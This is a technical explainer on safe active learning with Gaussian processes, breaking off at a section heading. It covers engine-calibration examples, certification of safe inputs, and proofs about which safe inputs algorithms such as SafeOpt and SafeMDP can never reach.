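# Safe Exploration in Active Learning: What Is Never Sampled and How to Report the Learned Function's Error

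## The problem: learning a function when some inputs must not be tried

Safe active learning is a family of machine-learning methods for learning an unknown function from measurements when some possible measurements would do damage. The algorithm chooses its measurements one at a time, to learn as much as possible from a small number of them. It may choose only inputs for which its current model predicts, with high confidence, that the system will stay within its safety limit. Some safe inputs never pass this test, so the algorithm never measures them, and the learned function can be badly wrong there.

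Engine calibration is the usual example. In a gasoline engine, a pump driven by the crankshaft compresses fuel into a pipe called the rail, which feeds the injectors. In *Safe and Dynamic Design of Experiments*, a doctoral thesis written with the engineering company Bosch, Schillinger (2019) models the rail pressure as a function of the engine speed and the pump actuation, which controls how much fuel the pump delivers. Some combinations of the two raise the pressure above what the components can withstand. A relief valve protects them, but it is an emergency device that isn't designed to open often, so an experimenter cannot try every combination and rely on the valve.

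The engineer knows the pressure limit in advance, but not which combinations of speed and actuation stay below it. Identifying them requires knowing how the pressure depends on speed and actuation, and the measurements are meant to find that out. *Learning how to safely explore dynamic systems* (Zimmer, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports measurements on a real car with a limit of 18 MPa, roughly 180 times atmospheric pressure. Schillinger gives a simpler case, a basin that fills through a valve and drains through a pipe at the bottom. The highest safe water level is obvious, but it takes experiments to learn how far the valve can open before the basin overflows.

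Similar problems arise with heat, patients and electronic components. Zimmer and colleagues also model an engine's emissions while keeping its temperature below a threshold. *Automated and Risk-Aware Engine Control Calibration Using Constrained Bayesian Optimization* (2025) limits both peak pressure and how fast pressure rises. In therapy for spinal cord injuries, a badly chosen pattern of electrical stimulation can be painful. *Autonomous Reliability Qualification of Ga2O3-based diode sensors via Safe Active Learning* (2026) applies the approach to gallium-oxide diode sensors.

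### Target function, safety function and seed data

The problem involves two unknown functions. The algorithm is trying to learn the target function f, for example the emissions of an engine at each setting. An input x is safe if the value of the safety function, q(x), is at or above a threshold T. The two functions can describe the same quantity, as with the rail pressure, or different ones, as with emissions and temperature. Each measurement returns a noisy reading of both. Li, Duennbier and colleagues (2024), in *Global Safe Sequential Learning via Efficient Knowledge Transfer*, state the goal as learning an accurate model of f on the safe part of the input space from as few measurements as possible.

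An upper limit fits the same scheme after a change of sign. If a pressure must stay below 18 MPa, the safety function is 18 minus the pressure, with T = 0. Zimmer, Meister and Nguyen-Tuong (2024), in *Safe Active Learning for Time-Series Modeling with Gaussian Processes*, use a curved version, 1 − exp((ψ − ψ_max)/λ), where ψ is the measured pressure, ψ_max the limit and λ a scale that the user sets. With a limit of 18 MPa and λ = 2 MPa, a pressure of 16 MPa gives 0.63, 18 MPa gives 0, and 20 MPa gives −1.72. The value levels off near 1 far below the limit, so two pressures in that range get almost the same value.

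To start, the algorithm also needs seed data, a few measurements that a domain expert supplies from a small area the expert already knows to be safe. Without seed data and some assumption about how smooth q is, the algorithm could not use any measurement to judge the safety of the next one.

### Gaussian process regression

The core literature models both functions with Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process (GP) gives a bell curve for the function's value at every input, whose mean μ(x) is the best guess and whose standard deviation σ(x) is the uncertainty. The mean follows the data and the standard deviation is small near existing measurements, while predictions far from them return to what the model assumed before any data came in. *Active Learning for Gaussian Process Regression Under Self-Induced Boltzmann Weights* (2026) says that GPs suit active learning because they have exact formulas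 for updating the prediction and give calibrated estimates of uncertainty.

The kernel k(x, x′) sets how strongly the function values at two inputs are correlated. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel, exp(−d²/2ℓ²) for two inputs at distance d, where ℓ is the lengthscale. Inputs one lengthscale apart have a correlation of 0.61, and inputs three lengthscales apart one of 0.01. For a GP with prior mean zero, measured values y and noise variance τ², the prediction at a new input x is

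μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + τ²I)⁻¹ y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + τ²I)⁻¹ k(x)

Here k(x) is the list of correlations between x and the measured inputs, K is the table of correlations among the measured inputs, and I is the identity matrix. The mean is a weighted sum of the measured values. The variance is its prior value k(x, x) minus an amount that depends on how close x is to the data.

With a single measurement, the matrices become ordinary numbers. Suppose a seed measurement at x = 0 gave a safety reading of 1.0, and the prior variance is 1, the noise variance is 0.01 and the lengthscale is 1. Then μ(x) = k/1.01 and σ²(x) = 1 − k²/1.01, where k is the correlation between x and the seed input. The last column of the table is the mean minus two standard deviations, a cautious estimate of q.

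| Distance from the seed | Correlation k | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean − 2 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.02 |
| 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.48 | −0.08 |
| 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.99 |
| 3.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.00 | −1.99 |

With a threshold of T = 0, the best guess is "safe" in every row, but the cautious estimate stays above the threshold only up to a distance of about 0.45.

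### The standard loop

Safe active learning repeats the following steps until the budget of measurements runs out.

1. Fit one GP to the readings of the target function and another to the readings of the safety function.
2. Go through a list of candidate inputs and certify each x for which μ_q(x) − βσ_q(x) ≥ T, where μ_q and σ_q are the mean and standard deviation for the safety function. The inputs that pass form the certified safe set.
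3. Among the certified inputs, choose the one where the prediction of f is most uncertain.
4. Measure there, and record the readings of both functions.
5. Add the readings to the data and go back to the first step.

If there are several safety limits, an input has to pass the test for each. The list of candidates is usually finite, and Li and colleagues note that it can contain tens or hundreds of thousands of inputs.

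In the worked example, with candidates spaced 0.05 apart and β = 2, the certified safe set runs from −0.45 to 0.45. If f has the same kernel and noise as q, its uncertainty is largest at the two ends, and the algorithm picks one of them, say 0.45. If the safety reading there is also 1.0, the formulas for two measurements certify every candidate from −0.55 to 1.00, more than doubling the safe set's reach on that side. In a two-dimensional illustration by Zimmer and colleagues, the certified set grows in the same way from a small rectangle until it matches the true safe area after about two dozen rounds, while the error of the learned function falls.

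The confidence multiplier β controls how cautious the loop is. Li and colleagues used β = 2 in their experiments, which means each certified input has at least a 97.7 per cent probability of being safe, according to the model. Schillinger typically used either 2.33, which corresponds to 99 per cent, or 0, which corresponds to 50 per cent and requires only that the model's best guess be safe. Zimmer, Meister and Nguyen-Tuong point out that if complete certainty were required, the algorithm would never leave the initial safe area.

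These probabilities apply to one measurement, and the risk adds up over a run. Zimmer, Meister and Nguyen-Tuong therefore divide the total risk the user will accept by the number of planned measurements. A 5 per cent risk over 100 measurements leaves 0.05 per cent for each, which means a β of about 3.3. Their proof assumes that the GP's uncertainty about the safety function is correct. This is a strong assumption at the start of a run, because the user has to set the lengthscale beforehand or estimate it from the few seed measurements. Schillinger found that lengthscales estimated from little data are often too long. The model then treats distant inputs as similar to the seed and classifies far too many of them as safe. In an artificial example with three measurements, the estimated safe region was much larger than the true one.

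The third step of the loop needs a precise meaning for "most uncertain". The usual acquisition rule is to choose the input with the highest predictive entropy. Entropy, in information theory, measures how much one can expect to learn from seeing the outcome of a random quantity. For a bell curve with variance σ² it equals ½ log(2πeσ²). The mean does not appear in this formula, because shifting a bell curve to the left or right leaves its spread unchanged. The logarithm rises whenever σ² rises, so the input with the highest entropy is always the input with the largest predictive variance. In the example, before the second measurement, the variance was 0.19 at the edge of the certified set and 0.01 at the seed input, and the entropies were 0.59 and −0.89. (The entropy of a continuous quantity can be negative; only the order matters here.)

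In one variant, Li and colleagues add the entropy of the safety function to that of the target function, which amounts to choosing the input with the largest product of the two variances. In another, Zimmer, Meister and Nguyen-Tuong plan whole ramps of the engine settings instead of single points, and replace the variance with the determinant of a covariance matrix, which measures the joint uncertainty along the ramp.

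The variance formula contains the measured inputs but not the measured values y, so as long as the kernel stays the same, readings of the target function don't affect where the algorithm measures next. Only the safety readings do, because they change the certified set. *Active Learning of Flows from Curve Observations using Gaussian Processes* (2026) describes a known weakness of this rule in ordinary active learning. With the squared exponential kernel, choosing inputs with high uncertainty tends to put measurements at the boundary of the domain, where each one gives less information about the function as a whole. In safe active learning, the boundary is often the edge of the certified set, and measurements there are less wasteful because they help to enlarge the set.

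### Two origins and two goals

Two papers from 2015 began this line of work. In *Safe Exploration for Active Learning with Gaussian Processes*, Schreiter, Nguyen-Tuong and colleagues (2015) aimed to learn models of technical systems such as combustion engines and gas turbines from a limited number of measurements. They combined the entropy rule with a GP that separates safe from unsafe inputs, and derived an upper bound on the probability of failure. They tested the method on the simulated task of holding up an inverted pendulum.

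Their safety model differs slightly from the one in the loop above because it is a classifier that accepts graded safety readings where they exist and plain labels, "safe" or "unsafe", where they do not. Schillinger explains the reason with a temperature limit. A system may tolerate a slight excess long enough for a reading, but a large excess would destroy it, and the experimenter would learn only that the setting was unsafe. Labels turned out to carry little information. In one of Schillinger's artificial examples, the algorithm measured five unsafe inputs close together before it found a safe one, since each label established only that q was somewhere below the threshold. Schillinger replaced the classifier with ordinary GP regression on graded readings. Zimmer and colleagues also prefer regression, because exploration approaches the safety boundary slowly when the model predicts the distance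 to the critical level.

The other paper, *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015), comes from optimization. Sui and colleagues look for the input with the highest value of an unknown function without sampling any value below a threshold, so one function serves as both target and safety function. Their algorithm, SafeOpt, certifies inputs mainly through a Lipschitz constant L, a bound on how steeply the function can change. In the worked example, the cautious estimate at the seed input is 0.79, so if q cannot fall by more than 1 per unit of distance, everything within 0.79 of the seed must be safe. Sui and colleagues also describe a variant that certifies inputs using only the GP's confidence bounds, as the standard loop does.

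Li and colleagues note that the two methods are so similar that one can turn safe active learning into safe optimization by changing the acquisition rule. But their goals differ, and so does the harm from leaving a safe input unmeasured. SafeOpt chooses its next measurement from the certified inputs that could still turn out to be the best or whose measurement could enlarge the certified set. It therefore stops measuring a stretch of inputs once the model is confident that the values there are mediocre and that measuring there would not enlarge the set. Safe active learning still needs an accurate model of that stretch, because its goal is accuracy everywhere that is safe.

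The same holds for safe inputs that the algorithm cannot reach. An optimizer loses nothing by missing them if the best input lies elsewhere, and Sui and colleagues define success as coming close to the best *reachable* value. But when the goal is to learn the function, any unreachable part of the safe region leaves a gap in the model. A guarantee for safe optimization therefore cannot replace a guarantee about the learned function.

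### Truly safe, reachable, certified and sampled inputs

Four sets of inputs are easy to confuse in discussions of safe active learning, and the worked example can help distinguish them. Suppose the true safety function is at or above the threshold between −2 and 3 and between 8 and 10, and below it everywhere else. The seed measurement was at 0 and the second at 0.45.

The true safe region consists of both intervals, −2 to 3 and 8 to 10. Only an outside observer, such as a researcher who wrote the test function, knows it.

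The reachable safe region is the set of inputs that the algorithm could eventually certify, starting from the seed data and measuring only certified inputs. Here it covers the interval from −2 to 3 except for a little at each end, where q is so close to the threshold that some doubt always remains. The interval from 8 to 10 begins five lengthscales to the right of the first interval. At that distance the model's mean is close to 0, its standard deviation close to 1 and its cautious estimate close to −2, whatever the readings in the first interval. Li and colleagues plot a function of this shape, in which further measurements in one safe region leave the certified set almost unchanged. They also prove that standard kernels confine exploration in this way.

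Sui and colleagues define reachability formally for the Lipschitz version. The reachable set starts as the seed inputs. Each step adds every input x for which some input x′ already in the set satisfies q(x′) − ε − L·d(x′, x) ≥ T, where d is the distance between the two inputs and ε is the error that remains in the estimate of q because measurements are noisy. The steps repeat until no more inputs can be added. With the confidence-bound rule, the reachable region depends instead on the kernel, the lengthscale and β, so two algorithms applied to the same system can have different reachable regions.

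The certified safe set contains the candidates that the current model classifies as safe, which at this point are those from −0.55 to 1.00. It changes after every measurement. In SafeOpt it can only grow, because the algorithm never widens a confidence interval after narrowing it. In the standard loop it can also shrink, for example when a new fit gives a shorter lengthscale.

The sampled inputs are just 0 and 0.45.

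In this example, each set lies inside the one before it, provided the safety model is correct. If the model is overconfident, the certified set includes unsafe inputs, and some of the sampled inputs may be unsafe too.

Certification also concerns only q, so an input can be certified long before the algorithm has learned much about f there. Suppose f varies faster than q, with a lengthscale of 0.3 instead of 1. After the two measurements, the input 1.00 is certified, but the standard deviation of f there is still 0.98, barely below its value of 1 before any data. The algorithm can reduce this uncertainty by taking more measurements there, but it cannot do the same in the interval from 8 to 10, where it is not allowed to measure.

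### Measures of error, reach and safety

Four measures recur in the experiments, though authors name and scale them differently.

- RMSE, the root mean square error, is the square root of the average squared gap between the model's predictions of f and the test values, and it depends on where the test inputs lie.
- Safe coverage is the share of the true safe region that is in the certified safe set.
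- The false-safe rate is the share of all candidate inputs that the model certifies although they are unsafe.
- The violation rate is the share of the measurements actually taken that broke the safety limit.

Schillinger divides the RMSE by the mean of the measured outputs and calls this NRMSE. Schillinger's "sensitivity" is the fraction of safe test points that the model classifies correctly, which corresponds to safe coverage. Li and colleagues report the correctly certified area as a share of all candidates, so dividing it by the safe share of the candidates gives safe coverage.

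In the worked example, 142 candidates are truly safe and the model has certified 32 of them, so its safe coverage is 23 per cent. The false-safe rate and the violation rate are both zero. Even if the algorithm certified every candidate from −2 to 3, its safe coverage would reach only 71 per cent.

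## What proofs show about which safe inputs can be reached

In the worked example, an unsafe gap keeps the algorithm out of the safe interval from 8 to 10. A gap like this is the best-known reason why an algorithm never measures a safe input, but there are four others:

- Near the safety boundary, the algorithm keeps a margin for its own uncertainty, which rules out inputs that are only just safe.
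- An over-cautious assumption about how steeply q can change may halt the growth of the certified set well before the boundary.
- The acquisition rule may keep choosing inputs whose readings do nothing to enlarge the certified set.
- In a system that moves from state to state, such as a rover, a state may be safe but have no safe way back.

Mathematical results exist for all five. Some of the limits hold no matter how many measurements the algorithm takes, and others hold only for a given number of measurements.

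### A limit on certification far from the data

Li and colleagues prove an upper limit on how confident a GP can be that an input far from its data is safe. They make four assumptions:

- The safety function follows a GP with prior mean zero and a prior variance of at most 1.
- The readings carry Gaussian noise with variance τ².
- The sum of the squared safety readings is at most N, the number of measurements. Data scaled to mean zero and variance 1 meet this condition.
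- The correlation between two inputs fades with distance: for every δ > 0 there is a radius r such that inputs at least r apart have a correlation of at most δ.

Most common kernels satisfy the last assumption. The cosine kernel does not, because its correlation rises again at regular distances.

Now take an input x* at least r away from all N measured inputs, where δ is smaller than τ/√N. If the prior variance is 1, the theorem gives

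P(q(x*) ≥ T) ≤ Φ( (Nδ/τ² − T) / √(1 − Nδ²/τ²) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The algorithm certifies x* only if the probability on the left is at least Φ(β), so it cannot certify x* while the right-hand side is below Φ(β).

The proof bounds the GP's mean and variance at x*. The mean is k(x*)ᵀ(K + τ²I)⁻¹y. Each of the N entries of k(x*) is at most δ, so its length is at most δ√N. The length of y is at most √N by assumption. The matrix K has no negative eigenvalues, so those of K + τ²I are at least τ², and multiplying a vector by the inverse matrix increases its length by a factor of at most 1/τ². The mean is therefore at most Nδ/τ². The same reasoning shows that the data reduce the variance at x* by at most Nδ²/τ². Far from the data, δ approaches zero and the bound on the probability of safety approaches Φ(−T), its value before any measurement,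 which is 50 per cent when T = 0.

Li and colleagues also show that the theorem is useful in practice for any positive β if T is zero or positive, but only for β larger than |T| if T is negative. With T = −3 and β = 2, for example, the prior mean minus two standard deviations is −2, so the model would certify every input before the first measurement, which makes the threshold irrelevant to safe learning.

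The proof does not use the acquisition rule, so the limit also applies to safe optimization, as long as the algorithm certifies inputs with the GP's confidence bounds.

### Whether "never" follows from the theorem

Li and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a one-dimensional safety function that has two safe regions. The example has 10 measurements in one region, a noise variance of 0.01 and a threshold of 0. It uses the Matérn-5/2 kernel, which produces rougher functions than the squared exponential, and fitting it to the data gives a lengthscale of 0.1256. With β = 2, the limit reaches Φ(2) when 10δ/0.01 = 2, so δ = 0.002. The Matérn-5/2 correlation falls to 0.002 at a distance of 4.485 lengthscales, or about 0.56.

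They put the gap between the two regions at more than 0.7 and conclude that conventional methods never explore the second one. (Solving their formula for q = 0 gives a gap nearer 0.67, which is still wider than 0.56.)

But the radius of 0.56 is for 10 measurements, and the algorithm goes on measuring. As N grows, δ has to shrink in proportion to keep Nδ/τ² at 2, so the radius increases:

| Measurements N | Correlation δ | Radius in lengthscales | Radius |
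|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.002 | 4.49 | 0.56 |
| 110 | 0.00018 | 5.74 | 0.72 |
| 1,000 | 0.00002 | 6.88 | 0.86 |

After about 80 measurements, the radius exceeds 0.7 and the theorem no longer rules out that the algorithm certifies an input in the second region. Ordinary runs can be this long, since Li and colleagues add between 50 and 200 measurements to the initial data in their experiments. The theorem alone therefore doesn't prove that the algorithm never reaches the second region.

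The limit loosens because it is based on the worst case at every step. Each new reading counts as fresh evidence about x*, although readings from the same region largely repeat one another. Suppose all 10 measurements were taken at one input whose correlation with x* is 0.002, and each returned 1.0. The limit on the mean at x* would be 2, but the actual mean would be 0.002, and more readings at that input would barely change it. Li and colleagues note that GPs explore less in practice than their theorem permits.

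### A sharper limit for one kernel

A permanent limit is easy to derive for the exponential kernel, exp(−d/ℓ), also known as Matérn-1/2. This is because, in one dimension, once q is known exactly at some point, measurements further back add no information about q ahead of that point.

Suppose the algorithm knows q without noise everywhere up to a point where its value is v, with prior mean zero, prior variance 1 and T = 0. At a distance of s lengthscales beyond that point, the mean is v·e⁻ˢ and the variance is 1 − e⁻²ˢ. The algorithm certifies the input if

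v·e⁻ˢ ≥ β√(1 − e⁻²ˢ)

Squaring both sides and solving for s gives

s ≤ ½ ln(1 + v²/β²)

This is the longest step the algorithm can take beyond what it knows. With β = 2:

| Value v at the last known point | Longest step, in lengthscales |
|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.35 |
| 1.0 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 0 | 0 |

At the edge of a gap, q falls to the threshold, so v and the step size both fall to zero. The algorithm could only cross by jumping from an earlier point where q is still high, before it has measured the edge. To cross a gap of g lengthscales, it needs v ≥ β√(e²ᵍ − 1). That means v must be at least 5.1 prior standard deviations for a gap of one lengthscale, and at least 297 for the five-lengthscale gap in the worked example. More measurements don't help, since the calculation already assumes perfect knowledge of the first region. Noise usually makes certification harder, because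 it adds to the variance.

For this kernel, 10 measurements and the same noise, the general theorem excludes only inputs more than 6.2 lengthscales from the data, but the longest possible step from v = 1 is about 1/55 of that distance.

A similar calculation confirms the conclusion of Li and colleagues for their example, for any number of measurements, as long as the lengthscale stays fixed. With the Matérn-5/2 kernel, predictions beyond the last known point depend only on the value, slope and curvature of q there. Even if each of these is three prior standard deviations from zero in the direction that raises the prediction, the mean at a distance of 0.7 is only about 0.003, while certification with β = 2 requires about 2.

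The squared exponential kernel is an exception in theory. Functions drawn from it are so smooth that knowing one exactly on any interval determines it everywhere, so unlimited data from the first region would eventually reveal the function in the second. This has little practical value because the extrapolation depends on tiny differences between readings, which noise hides. The model is more likely to certify inputs across a gap after a refit increases the lengthscale, but the certificate then depends on the new lengthscale being accurate.

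In two or more dimensions, an unsafe area separates two safe regions only if there is no safe route around it. If it does separate them, the algorithm needs something more to reach the second region, such as seed data from that region, data from a related task or, as in *GoSafe* (2021), a backup that can stop a risky trial in time.

### The margin at the safety boundary

Even within the first region, some inputs near the edge remain uncertified. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, n readings at one input alone leave a standard deviation of about 0.1/√n in the estimate of q there, so with β = 2 the value of q must exceed the threshold by about 0.2/√n. That takes 16 readings if q is 0.05 above the threshold and 400 if it is 0.01 above. If q is exactly at the threshold, no number of readings is reliably enough. The algorithm also has to certify an input before it can measure there,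 so the information needed to certify it must first come from readings at safer neighbours.

How much of the safe region is lost depends on the slope of q. If q falls to the threshold at a rate of 0.5 per unit of distance, a margin of 0.05 removes a strip 0.1 wide. If q levels off just above the threshold, the same margin can remove a large area.

### SafeOpt's reachable set

SafeOpt, the optimization algorithm of Sui and colleagues, has a different certification rule, and its limits are easier to state exactly. For each input x the algorithm keeps a lower bound l(x) on the safety function. It certifies a new input x′ if some certified input x satisfies

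l(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ T

The left-hand side is the lowest value that q could have at x′. The reachable set defined earlier comes from repeating this rule with q(x) − ε in place of l(x), where ε is the tolerated error. Sui and colleagues note that no algorithm that knows q only to within ε can certify any input outside this set as safe. This assumes that the algorithm extends safety from one input to another only through the Lipschitz constant. An algorithm that also uses the GP's confidence bounds can sometimes certify inputs outside it.

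If L is valid, this rule can never cross a gap, however narrow. Suppose an unsafe input z lies on the straight line between x and x′. Then q(z) is below T, and q(x) can exceed q(z) by at most L·d(x, z). So q(x) is less than T + L·d(x, z), which is less than T + L·d(x, x′), and the rule cannot certify x′ from x. This holds no matter how many measurements are taken.

A value of L that is too high also costs reach, because SafeOpt works with a finite list of candidates. To certify the next candidate at a spacing of h, it needs q(x) − ε ≥ T + L·h. Take candidates 0.05 apart, ε = 0.05 and T = 0, and let q equal 1 from 0 to 1 and then fall steadily to 0 at x = 3. The true steepest slope is 0.5. Starting from a seed at 0, the reachable set ends on the right at these points:

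| Assumed L | Last reachable candidate |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.90 |
| 1 | 2.85 |
| 10 | 1.95 |
| 20 | 0 (the seed) |

With L = 20, only inputs within 0.0475 of the seed can be certified as safe, and the nearest candidate is 0.05 away. A finer grid would solve this. As the spacing shrinks, the reachable set approaches 2.90 for any of these values of L, though a high L requires many more steps.

#### What the convergence theorem guarantees

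Sui and colleagues assume that the unknown function has a known Lipschitz constant L. They also assume a bound B on its squared RKHS norm, a measure of how large and irregular a function is relative to the kernel. The noise must be bounded and average zero, and the seed set must contain at least one input, all of them safe. The confidence multiplier has to follow the formula

β² = 2B + 300γₜ log³(t/p)

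where t is the number of the current measurement, p is the permitted probability of failure, and γₜ is the maximum information gain, the most that t measurements could reveal about the function. Under these conditions, two statements hold together with probability at least 1 − p:

- Every input that SafeOpt measures is safe.
- From measurement t* onwards, the certified input with the highest lower bound has a value within ε of the best value in the reachable set.

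The number t* is the smallest t for which t/(β²γₜ) is at least C(n + 1)/ε². Here n is the number of candidates reachable with zero tolerance, and C = 8/log(1 + 1/τ²).

The second statement concerns only the recommended optimum, not the accuracy of the learned function elsewhere. Its proof includes a result closer to what active learning needs. Sui and colleagues call a certified input an expander if an optimistic reading there could add a new candidate to the certified set. They show that once the uncertainty at all expanders is below ε, either the next measurement enlarges the certified set or the set already contains everything reachable. However, an input can enter the certified set because of a neighbour's reading and never be measured itself.

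The guarantee also takes effect only after a very large number of measurements. With n = 100, ε = 0.1, τ² = 0.01, B = 1, p = 0.05 and γₜ held at 5 (in reality it grows), t* is about four trillion measurements. At the hundredth measurement, the formula gives a β of about 810, whereas practical studies typically use 2. The theorem therefore shows where SafeOpt ends up in the long run, but little about how far it gets in 100 measurements.

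#### Separate safety functions and other smoothness assumptions

Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, extend the theorem to safety functions that differ from the target, as is usual in safe active learning. A new input must then pass the Lipschitz test for every safety function, but each test may use a different certified neighbour. They state that the resulting set excludes some inputs that satisfy the constraints.

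In practice L is hard to know. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) points out that some popular variants of SafeOpt compute their safe sets without it. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) replaces L·d(x, x′) with the RKHS norm of the safety function times a distance derived from the kernel, which is √(2 − 2k(x, x′)) for a kernel with variance 1.

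This version has a maximum step length. A function's value cannot exceed its norm, so the rule can certify x′ only if the kernel distance is at most 1, which means a correlation of at least one half. For the squared exponential kernel, the maximum step is 1.18 lengthscales. If the correlation falls with distance, this rule cannot jump over an unsafe input either, by the same argument as for the Lipschitz constant. The paper proves that its algorithm approaches the best reachable value, but it does not establish the limit on β's growth that a finite-time guarantee would require.

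### Choosing measurements that enlarge the certified set

The limits so far concern what an algorithm could certify with the right measurements, but a poor acquisition rule may never take those measurements. Sui and colleagues compare SafeOpt with the simpler Safe-UCB, which always measures the certified input with the highest upper confidence bound on the target. In some of their simulations, certified inputs near the boundary had low values, so Safe-UCB did not measure them and never found the better inputs beyond the boundary. SafeOpt avoids this by including the expanders among its options.

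The entropy rule of safe active learning is less vulnerable, because uncertainty about f is usually highest at the edge of the certified set. However, the rule's choices depend on f, while the set's growth depends on q. If f varies much faster than q, the rule takes many measurements in the interior, where they do little to expand the set. When the number of measurements is limited, this delay can leave safe inputs unreached, just as a permanent barrier would.

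*Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* (Bottero, Luis and colleagues, 2022) presents a sampling rule that directly aims to expand the set of inputs certified as safe. The rule uses the entropy of the yes-or-no answer to whether an input z is safe. This entropy is highest, at ln 2 (about 0.69), when the model gives even odds, and close to zero when the model is confident either way. The rule chooses a certified input x to measure and an input z anywhere in the domain so that measuring x is expected to reduce the entropy at z the most.

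The calculation closely approximates the entropy as ln 2 · exp(−(μ/σ)²/(π ln 2)), where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of q at z with T = 0. This approximation can be averaged over all possible readings with an exact formula.

In the worked example, after the single seed measurement at 0, the entropy for the input z = 1.00 is 0.53. A reading at 0.45, the edge of the certified set, would lower it to 0.25 on average, while a second reading at the seed would lower it by less than 0.001. The rule therefore favours the edge without needing a definition of an edge or a Lipschitz constant. It also accounts for the noise at x. Bottero and colleagues tested this in nine and ten dimensions with one half of the domain noisier than the other, and methods based on variance alone stayed in a smaller area around the starting point than this rule did.

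The 2022 paper's theorem shows that if the certified set stops growing and the posterior mean stays bounded, the variance of the safety function q eventually falls below any chosen level throughout the set. The algorithm therefore cannot leave a certified input uncertain forever if measuring it might have expanded the set. The theorem does not establish that the set grows to include everything reachable, which the paper leaves for future work. It also covers only q, so a separate target function could still be uncertain.

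*Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Bottero, Luis and colleagues, 2024) defines the reachable set through the GP posterior instead of a Lipschitz constant. Roughly, an input belongs to the set if every well-behaved GP that starts from the same seed would eventually certify it as safe. Bottero, Luis and colleagues prove that following their rule certifies the whole set.

The 2022 paper also shows that a badly chosen L can distort an acquisition rule's choices even when the algorithm doesn't use L to certify inputs. Bottero and colleagues ran a modified version of StageOpt, a SafeOpt variant that expands the certified set before optimizing. Their version certified inputs with the GP and used L only to identify expanders. The safety function was q(x) = e⁻ˣ + 0.05 with a threshold of 0, so every input was safe, but for large x, q was only about 0.05 above the threshold.

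Exploration stalled when L was too high, because no input there qualified as an expander. When L was too low, almost every input qualified, and the algorithm took measurements on the left, where q was high and little was left to gain.

### Systems in which the algorithm has to travel

An experimenter can often set an engine test bench or a simulator directly to any certified input, but a rover has to drive to each place it measures. The standard model for problems like the rover's is a Markov decision process (MDP), a set of states with actions that lead from one state to another.

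Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, extend SafeOpt's reachable set to MDPs with a finite number of states and known, deterministic actions. Only the safety of the states is unknown. In each round of expansion, a new state has to meet three conditions:

- The safety value of a state already in the set, minus ε and the Lipschitz term, shows that the new state is safe.
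- A single action leads to it from a state already in the set.
- From it, some sequence of actions leads back to the set through states that also pass the safety test.

The reachable set is again the result of repeating this until nothing changes.

The last condition, returnability, can exclude a safe state next to the rover. Suppose a rover at A can drive down a slope to B but cannot climb back up. The only way out of B is through C, which leads back to A. Even if the rover has established that B is safe, it is not allowed to enter B until it has also established that C is safe. If C is unsafe, or if the rover cannot judge C from a distance, it never measures B. Without this condition, the rover could end up in B with no safe action left.

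Turchetta and colleagues call exploration complete if the algorithm eventually certifies every state that is reachable with tolerance ε, and certifies only states that are reachable with zero tolerance. They prove that their algorithm, SafeMDP, achieves this with high probability. States that are reachable with zero tolerance but not with tolerance ε may or may not be certified.

*Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) replaces the GP with a local average of nearby readings, which takes much less computation. It keeps the conditions on reaching a state and returning from it, and again assumes a known L. The averaging introduces an error of up to Lλ, where λ is the radius of the neighbourhood. This error does not shrink with more data, so the margin at the boundary stays at least that wide unless the user chooses a smaller λ.

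In their tests, however, the algorithm found nearly three times as many safe states as the GP-based method used for comparison, without a safety violation. A permanent margin in the proof therefore does not necessarily mean that the algorithm will find fewer safe states in a run of realistic length.

### The connected component

The most recent result applies to reinforcement learning in continuous spaces, where an algorithm learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) defines a policy as safe if its expected cost over an episode stays within a limit. The algorithm samples many possible versions of the system's behaviour from a GP and accepts a policy only if it is safe by a margin in all of them. With enough samples, at least one is very likely to be close to the real system.

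Their theorem guarantees that the algorithm stops after a finite number of episodes and returns a policy whose reward is within ε of the best in a subset of the safe policies. Every policy in this subset is connected to the policies known to be safe at the start by a continuous path. All policies along the path, including both ends, must have a true cost below the limit by at least a margin ξ, the safety tightening. A safe policy outside this subset, for example in a separate component, may have a higher reward.

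The extent of the component depends on ξ. Vignola and colleagues illustrate two regions that merge when ξ is zero but are separate when ξ is larger. The theorem requires ξ to be larger than ε + ζ√m·H²·c/σ. Here ε is the accuracy that the user demands, ζ is the permitted gap between the closest sample and the real system, m is the number of state variables, H is the number of steps in an episode, c is the highest possible cost per step, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise in the system.

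With 4 state variables, 100 steps, a maximum cost of 1 per step and σ = 0.1, the second term is 200,000 times ζ. An episode can cost at most 100, and keeping this term below 1 requires ζ to be below 0.000005. A smaller ζ requires more samples, so the theoretical reach depends partly on computing power. Vignola and colleagues report that, in practice, far fewer samples are enough than the theory requires.

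The same dependence exists in safe active learning, where the margin at the boundary can close off a narrow passage. Suppose two large safe areas are joined by a strip in which q is 0.04 above the threshold. On a fine enough grid, SafeOpt's reachable set includes the second area if ε is 0.02 but not if it is 0.05. With the GP rule, a β of 2 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, certifying an input in the strip takes the equivalent of about 25 readings there. A run that ends slightly too early may therefore miss the entire second area, even though a safe path leads to it.

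## What proofs show about the error that remains

An algorithm that must provably keep the risk of a violation low has to stay close to inputs it has already measured, which limits its ability to reduce error by measuring where its predictions are most uncertain. This slows learning even at inputs the algorithm can reach. At inputs it cannot reach, some error usually remains however long it measures, and in simple cases one can calculate how much.

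### Dividing the risk over a run

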